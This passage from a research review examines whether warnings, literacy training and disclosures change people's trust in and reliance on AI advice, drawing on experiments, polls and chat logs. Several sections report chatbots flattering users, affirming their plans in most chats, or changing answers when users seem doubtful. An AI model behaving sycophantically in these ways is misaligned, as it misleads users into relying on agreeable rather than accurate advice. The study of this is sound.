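| Chatbot's objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

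Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, and so may offer "a false sense of protection". They suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change, or that people may assume the warnings apply to others.

But both measures of influence are also ratings. The researchers call them behavioural outcomes, yet participants only rated, from 1 to 7, whether they had been in the right and whether they should do things such as apologise, and nobody recorded whether they did. The experiment therefore compares people's opinions of the chatbot with their opinions of themselves, and does not measure reliance. The rating closest to reliance, the likelihood of using the chatbot again, did fall.

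The effects on trust and on feeling in the right were also similar in size. With about 650 people in each group, an effect had to reach about 0.11 to be significant. The effects on performance trust and objectivity just reached that level, and those on feeling in the right fell just short. (The paper gives p values of about 0.01 for some effects of −0.11 in the third group, but with groups of this size the p value for such an effect would be about 0.05.) The effects on feeling in the right are about as large as expected if trust had the fairly strong influence supposed above, since half of 0.18 is 0.09.

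Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that they would conclude a banner made no meaningful difference to the chatbot's influence only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four tests of the explicit warnings, only the test of the longer warning's effect on intentions to repair the conflict met this standard. In the other three, the largest improvement within the interval was between 0.17 and 0.20. These three results are inconclusive, and a larger experiment might find that the warnings help a little.

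Even a perfect warning might have had a small average effect, because the conflicts were again ambiguous and some participants presumably had no reason to change their minds. All participants also talked to the sycophantic model, so the experiment can't show how much influence a warning could have removed.

### Telling people to be sceptical

Telling people to distrust a system may not even make them distrust it. In Peters and Scharlau (2025), *Interacting with fallible AI*, 131 people sorted images into two categories, first alone and then with a simulated AI system. Some sorted coloured shapes, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The system's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in stages to 45%, and then recovered.

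Everyone heard that the system was very good but could make mistakes. Half were also told that human intuition was a useful guide to its errors, and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. This made no clear difference to reported trust or distrust. Nor did it change how often people switched to the system's answer:

| Advice | Told to be cautious | Not told |
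|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 34.3% switched | 34.8% switched |
| Right | 74.4% switched | 74.0% switched |

According to the abstract, the instruction worsened performance, but the evidence for this is slight. Peters and Scharlau scored how well people told the two categories apart, with 0 meaning they were guessing. Help from the AI raised this score by 0.85 among people told to be cautious and by 0.89 among the rest, and the intervals around these figures largely overlap. The cautious group gained somewhat less from correct advice, and any protection the instruction gave against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

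Since the instruction did not change reported trust, the experiment can't show whether a change in trust would have changed behaviour. The system's errors may provide a better test. Peters and Scharlau report that trust fell during the bad phase and stayed low after the advice recovered, although people's performance returned to its earlier level. That would mean people resumed using advice they now trusted less. However, according to the abstract, trust rose after the advice got worse, so the direction of the change is uncertain.

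People who reported more trust switched to the system's answer more often (r = 0.43, well above the usual correlation of around 0.2). Each person made 216 decisions with the AI and rated their trust five times, so the result fits the view that noisy scores weaken the correlation in shorter experiments.

A written warning reduced reliance on bad advice in at least one experiment. In Bo and colleagues' study with law school questions and jars of beans, one group got a reminder to verify the information with each piece of GPT-4o's advice. On the law questions, people who saw the reminder rejected bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% without it, and were no less likely to accept good advice. They rated the advice as less helpful but not significantly less accurate.

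The reminder did not improve the balance between following good and bad advice on the jar task. The improvement on the law questions was only just significant (p = 0.04 for the ratio of good to bad advice followed), and the experiment compared three interventions on two tasks. Peters and Scharlau suspect that a warning works better when people see it throughout instead of once at the start. Bo's reminder fits that idea, but the banners on the sycophantic chatbot were also always visible and had at most a small effect on its influence.

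### Lessons about how language models work

Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether teaching high school students about ChatGPT would make them more sceptical of it. The students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. A randomly chosen group first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. It did make students more likely to ignore correct suggestions.

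A longer lesson with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

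Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3).

The pupils answered a questionnaire about AI before and after the workshop, covering six topics including trust. Their answers shifted slightly overall, but no change on any one topic was significant after correction for the number of topics tested. Questionnaire scores also did not predict how carefully pupils used the chatbot. A teacher who judged the workshop by the questionnaire might have thought it had failed.

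The workshop may have succeeded because pupils practised checking, whereas Puppart and Aru's students only read about the model's faults. But the two studies also measured different things, one whether participants rejected incomplete prompts and the other whether they rejected wrong answers. The evidence for the workshop is also weaker, because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable instead of assigning individual pupils at random, and left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test.

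### Disclosing a particular fault

More specific information can change both trust and behaviour. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 252 people identify which of three American cities a photograph showed. A simulated AI system gave its answer and its confidence as a percentage. It was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

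In the first of two experiments, people received no information about whether the stated confidence was accurate. In the second, the researchers told them whether it was too high, too low or about right. These people also learned the correct answer after each of ten practice photographs, and the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice. Everyone then rated their trust in the AI's predictions from 1 to 7 and judged 30 more photographs without feedback:

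| AI's stated confidence | Trust, not told | Trust, told | Switching to AI's answer, not told | Switching to AI's answer, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 5.2 | 4.4 | 69.6% | 46.1% |
| About right | 5.2 | 5.0 | 57.0% | 58.8% |
| Too low | 5.0 | 4.4 | 40.5% | 44.9% |

When the AI was overconfident, disclosure lowered both trust and reliance. When it was underconfident, trust fell about as much, while switching rose slightly but not significantly. Two effects may have cancelled out. People who learn that an AI is more accurate than it claims have a reason to follow it more, but their lower trust may make them follow it less. When the stated confidence was about right, neither trust nor reliance changed significantly.

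Even the overconfident case doesn't prove that lower trust caused the lower reliance. A person told that "80% confident" really means about 70% has good reason to switch less often, however much they trust the system. People also overreacted, following the overconfident AI less than the well-calibrated one even though both were equally accurate. They accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so the accuracy they gained from using the AI did not improve significantly.

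Li and colleagues can't separate the effects of the disclosure and the feedback, because they introduced both together. They also ran the two experiments one after the other, so the participants who received the disclosure and those who did not may have differed in other ways.

Bo and colleagues tried a more detailed disclosure, highlighting the words in GPT-4o's advice that the model had been least sure of. With the highlighting, people rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and said it made them less confident. Bo and colleagues describe this as the intervention that affected reliance least, but on the law questions people rejected 62% of bad advice, up from 44%. They may also have rejected more good advice, although that change was not significant.

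Information about a model can change how people use it, even when that information has little to do with the task. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short personal pieces with an AI assistant. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey. Seeing the chart reduced the AI's share of the final text by an average of 20%.

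Most of the assistant's suggestions were neutral towards the values in the chart, so people were not simply rejecting suggestions that expressed values they disliked. The chart may have reminded them that the words were not their own. They were also writing about a favourite food or holiday, so they could easily write something else. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's answer to a hard maths puzzle may have no answer of their own.

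### Using reported trust to decide when to intervene

Reported trust can also be useful without anyone trying to change it. In Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), *Adjust for Trust*, members of the public answered school science questions with a simulated AI system, and doctors used one to diagnose patients from their symptoms. After each of 30 questions, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

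The ratings helped predict the next decision. Doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The correlation between trust and the switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the tasks. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all the decisions made at each level of trust and correlated the group averages, so these figures are not comparable with the usual correlations between individuals. Each rating also came just before the next decision about the same system.

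They then used the ratings to choose what to show. If trust was below 5, the system added an explanation supporting its answer. If trust was above 8, it added reasons the answer might be wrong. They also tested this with 30 people in each group using a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1. When trust was high, the reasons for doubt reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 56% to 42%. When trust was low, the explanations reduced rejection of right answers from 65% to 44%.

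With the simulated system, making highly trusting people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance. Showing distrustful people an "AI is thinking" message when no extra thinking was taking place did not help. People could therefore become more careful without first losing trust, as long as they had a reason to doubt the answer in front of them or some time to consider it.

These comparisons have a weakness, because an intervention can affect later trust and so change which people and decisions count as "high trust" or "low trust". When the researchers counted every disagreement, the benefits with the simulated system were smaller but mostly remained.

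The method would also be hard to use outside the laboratory. Ordinary users rarely learn the right answer after each question, and they would tire of rating a chatbot after every reply. Asking for ratings did not seem to alter reliance in this experiment. The researchers still needed the ratings, because they tried to infer trust from how people used the system and how often it was right, and could not reliably identify moments of high or low trust.

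### Much higher trust, similar donations

The largest difference in reported trust came from changing the adviser. In Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, people decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers promised to divide the winner's prize as the winner had chosen.

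People rated the language model as more trustworthy than the human advisers (5.6 compared with 4.4 out of 7) and its advice as more convincing. Both differences were about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly five times the largest effect of the warning banners. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

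When advisers named an amount, the model recommended donating £36.70 and people recommended £35.90, so participants who followed the advice completely would have given nearly the same amount in either case. Although this looks like the reverse of P20's case, with high trust and no influence, the advice may still have influenced what participants gave.

Suppose people had planned to give £27 and heard a suggestion of £36. A weight of advice of 0.2 would raise their donation by £1.80, and a weight of 0.4 would raise it by £3.60. Even if people followed the model twice as closely as they followed a person, average donations would differ by only £1.80. The experiment could not have detected a difference that small, because the 95% interval for each group's average extended about £4 in either direction.

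The comparison with no advice is also uncertain. The £4.60 difference is compatible with anything from the model reducing donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1.

Sycophancy may be one reason the recommendations were so similar. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 trials. In conversation it adapted to what users wanted, and it affirmed their plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. People may have trusted the model partly because it usually affirmed their plans. An experimenter could test whether that trust would make them follow its advice by having both kinds of adviser recommend the same amount, far from what each participant had planned.

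### Which interventions changed what

The table covers the interventions whose effects on ratings and behaviour can be compared:

| Intervention | Ratings of the system or its advice | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Banner saying the chatbot is AI | No clear change | Not measured |
| Banner warning of flattery | Slightly lower | Not measured |
| Instruction to be cautious | No clear change | No clear change |
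| Two-hour workshop | Little change | More careful use |
| Reminder to verify, law questions | Less helpful, but no less accurate | Better use of advice |
| Highlighting uncertain words, law questions | Lower | Less reliance on bad advice |
| Disclosing overconfidence, with feedback | Lower | Less reliance |
| Disclosing underconfidence, with feedback | Lower | No clear change |
| Language model instead of a human adviser | Much higher | No clear change |

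Ratings and behaviour clearly changed in the same direction in only two cases, when people learned that a system was overconfident and when they saw which words in its answers were uncertain. In both cases the information could help them judge particular answers, so it may have changed their behaviour directly and not by lowering their trust. The workshop changed behaviour with little effect on ratings, apparently by teaching pupils what to do with a doubtful answer. A fall in reported trust is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a warning to protect users, and a company that wants to know whether its warning does so has to test what users do with wrong advice.

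## What surveys and usage records show outside the laboratory

A popular claim based on opinion polls is that people increasingly use AI they don't trust. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 51% of American adults said they had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. Only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, called this contradiction "striking". The Decoder headlined its article about the poll *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, but trust had barely changed in a year.

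Other polls confirm that use is rising. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports Pew Research Center figures showing that 49% of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. But in the Quinnipiac poll, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

A person can dislike what AI is doing to society and still believe its answers. In the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, 73% of weekly users had at least some trust in AI's information and 47% expected AI to make society worse, so at least 20% of them held both views. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes Americans as "deeply skeptical" of AI because of its impact, its speed and the risk to personal information, rather than the accuracy of its answers.

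### How the question affects the answer

The claim is also common in reports about software developers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. The share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that trust was falling at the same time. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it.

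Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) changed the possible answers to its question about trust in AI, so its results are not directly comparable with those from 2025. It reports that 87% of developers had some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% the year before (the 2025 results give 33%). The 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks and people who trust it when they can easily verify the output. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could have chosen either of those answers in 2026 without any change of mind.

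These are the main surveys that asked about trust in AI's output:

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 1,397 US adults, phoned at random | How much of the time can you trust AI's information? | 21% most or almost all of the time, 49% only some, 27% hardly ever |
| NORC, November 2025 | 1,090 US adults, nationally representative | In general, how much do you trust AI's information? | 5% a lot, 45% some, 31% not much, 19% not at all |
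| *Large Language Models in the UK*, December 2025 | 2,002 UK adults from Prolific | How much do you trust chatbots' information on this topic? | 63–70% at least somewhat on five topics, 38% on relationships |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 33,244 developers who chose to take part | How much do you trust the accuracy of AI tools' output? | 33% trust, 46% distrust |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | 14,304 developers who chose to take part | How much do you trust AI's output in your work? | 48% when they can easily verify it, 12% not for most tasks |

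Nearly half of Quinnipiac's respondents said they could trust AI "only some of the time". Someone who trusts a chatbot on recipes but not on tax law might well choose this answer. Counting it as distrust means that 76% of Americans distrust AI's information, while counting it as trust means that 70% trust it.

The developer figures also come from a survey that anyone can take, and Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data. Programmers who now take all their questions to a chatbot are probably less likely to see the invitation, so they may be underrepresented.

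### Same totals, different people

Even if use and distrust both rise, the people who start using AI may not be the people who distrust it. Suppose two towns of 100 people begin in the same position:

| | Both towns, last year | Town A, this year | Town B, this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI and trust it | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Use AI and distrust it | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Don't use AI but trust it | 30 | 0 | 30 |
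| Don't use AI and distrust it | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| **All users** | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| **All who distrust it** | 30 | 40 | 40 |

AI use rose by 20 points and distrust by 10 in both towns, so a pollster who published only the totals would report the same results for each. But half of all users in town B distrust the AI they use, while none do in town A, where the new users already trusted AI and some non-users came to distrust it.

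Survey totals set a minimum for how many people use AI they distrust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 78.5% of developers used AI tools and 45.7% distrusted their accuracy. Even if every non-user distrusted the tools, about 24% of developers must have used tools they distrusted. The popular claim is partly right for this group. In the Quinnipiac poll, the minimum depends on what counts as distrust. If only trusting AI "hardly ever" counts, the minimum is zero, because the 27% who gave that answer may include none of the 51% who used AI for research. If trusting it "only some of the time" also counts, at least 27% of Americans used AI for research and distrusted it.

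NORC gives a better estimate because it published trust separately for each level of use. Among people who used AI in their personal lives every day, 80% had some or a lot of trust in it, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. Multiplying these figures by the size of each group gives roughly the following for every 100 American adults:

| | Trust AI's information | Distrust it |
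|---|---|---|
| Use AI in personal life | 43 | 20 |
| Never use it | 7 | 30 |

About a third of users distrust AI's information, and more than half of them use it only occasionally. Most distrustful people don't use it at all. Some of these nonusers may use AI at work, though, which NORC asked about separately. NORC also measured trust only once, so its data can't show whether the number of distrustful users is growing.

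### Heavier users trust AI more

In surveys, people who use AI trust it much more than people who don't. The two groups would trust it about equally if people generally used AI regardless of whether they trusted it. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, using chatbots at least weekly was by far the strongest predictor of trusting them, ahead of age, gender, education and politics. Regular users' odds of trusting a chatbot's information were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of less frequent users, depending on the topic. If half of the less frequent users trusted it on some topic, 77% to 82% of regular users would.

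Frequent users also report more positive attitudes towards AI in smaller or less representative surveys. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for those who used it less often. Among developers, 62% of all respondents and 71% of daily users view AI favourably, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

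NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence. But people who trust AI may also be more willing to try it, and people who lose trust may stop using it. Surveying each person only once can't separate these explanations.

Trust and use look more strongly linked in these surveys than in experiments, where the correlation is usually around 0.2. Based on the NORC estimates above, the correlation between trusting AI and using it at all is about 0.48. Much of that correlation comes from people who never use AI. Experiments on AI advice can't really study this group, because every participant has to see the advice. Among users alone, the correlation between trusting AI and using it at least weekly is only about 0.22. Trust seems to predict whether people use AI much better than it predicts how often users use it.

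People who do use AI may also have good reasons to consult a source they don't fully trust. The British respondents trusted experts and online search more than chatbots on every topic, and friends and family more on most. The researchers, Florence Enock and Helen Margetts, suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough and can reach immediately over a better one that is harder to reach. At least 47% of their respondents had mixed feelings about chatbots, since 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits and 70% were worried about the risks.

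The British figures are probably too high for the country as a whole. About 93% of the sample had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 survey by Ipsos for the BBC, and people who use chatbots more tend to trust them more. The high share of users in the sample affects the estimate of overall trust more than it affects the estimated difference between regular and occasional users.

Developers appear to limit their use to work they can check. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. That fits the 48% who trust AI when they can easily verify its output. Developers can distrust unchecked code and still generate it all day without contradiction if they test it before it reaches a customer, but the survey doesn't show how often they do.

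### What people say about checking, and what records show

People often say they check AI answers. Thirty-one of the 36 graduate students Viana and colleagues interviewed said they did. Sixteen percent of developers told Stack Overflow that they now visit the site more often to check the sources behind AI answers. Records of real conversations show how often users question an answer in the chat.

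In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, published in November 2026, Ahana Biswas and Yu-Ru Lin studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, taken from 98,007 conversations in two collections. One contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had shared publicly. The other contains ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to be recorded.

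A language model labelled a user's reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" It labelled the reply as challenging if the user said the answer was wrong or offered a correction, and as accepting if the user simply carried on. About a quarter of the pairs fitted none of these labels, usually because the answer made no claim to check or the reply did not address it.

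Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 answers. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases of either the labeling model had missed.

In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned over 70% of the answers. That tenth included 14% of the conversations about technical help, compared with 5% of those about writing, perhaps because technical mistakes are easier to notice.

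The chatbots rarely made checking easy. About 32% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% figure comes from an automated count that was right about two-thirds of the time, and the records may have lost some links that users saw on screen. When an answer suggested checking or consulting a source, the ratio of checking to accepting was only 23% higher than when it did not.

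The rate of 28.7% is compatible with 31 of 36 students saying they check answers, because the rate is the share of answers that users questioned, whereas the students said whether they check answers at all. Someone who questions every fourth answer would have a rate of 25% and could truthfully say that she checks.

The records also don't capture checking done outside the chat. A user who looks up a claim in another browser tab, finds it correct and continues the conversation counts as accepting. But asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a weak check, especially if the chatbot changes its answer whenever a user seems doubtful. The true rate of effective checking could therefore be higher or lower than 28.7%.

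Usage records do not show users' private beliefs or later decisions, and they leave out answers that got no reply. One such decision became public in *Mata v. Avianca*, where American lawyers submitted rulings that an AI system had invented, and a federal court sanctioned them.

To find out whether people exaggerate how much they check, researchers would need self-reports and usage records from the same people. They could ask volunteers how often they verify answers, then record their chats and web browsing for a month. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to collect such records in their experiment with factual questions, but only for six questions in one session.

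### Misreporting use and misreporting influence

The surveys also rely on people to report their own AI use, and estimates vary widely. In surveys taken within about five months of each other, 62% of American adults told NORC that they used AI in their personal lives, 49% told Pew that they had used a chatbot, and 27% told Quinnipiac that they had never used AI tools. Some of this variation comes from the questions, since "AI" covers more than chatbots. People may also forget occasions when they used AI or not realise that the summary above their search results counts.

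Others may hide their use because they fear that a teacher or employer will think them lazy or dishonest. Researchers can detect this by asking indirectly. They give half the respondents a list of four ordinary activities and ask only how many they have done. The other half get the same list with "used AI to write something for work" added. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40% of respondents have used AI for this. If only 25% admit it when asked directly, about 15% of respondents are concealing it.

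If some people hide their AI use, the number of distrustful users could be higher than it appears. Suppose that 30 of every 100 Americans appear to distrust AI and never use it, but 5 of those 30 use it secretly. If those five do distrust it, the number of distrustful users is 25 rather than 20. But people who hide their use may also pretend to distrust AI, in which case the five belong with the users who trust it.

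People can misreport how much they use AI without misjudging how far they follow it, and vice versa. A manager might say that she consults a chatbot twice a week when her account shows ten conversations. Her chat history would correct that, unless she also used another company's chatbot. She might also say that the chatbot never changes her mind, and the experiments on unnoticed influence suggest that she could believe this and be wrong. Her chat history wouldn't settle the question, because it rarely shows what she would have decided without the chatbot.
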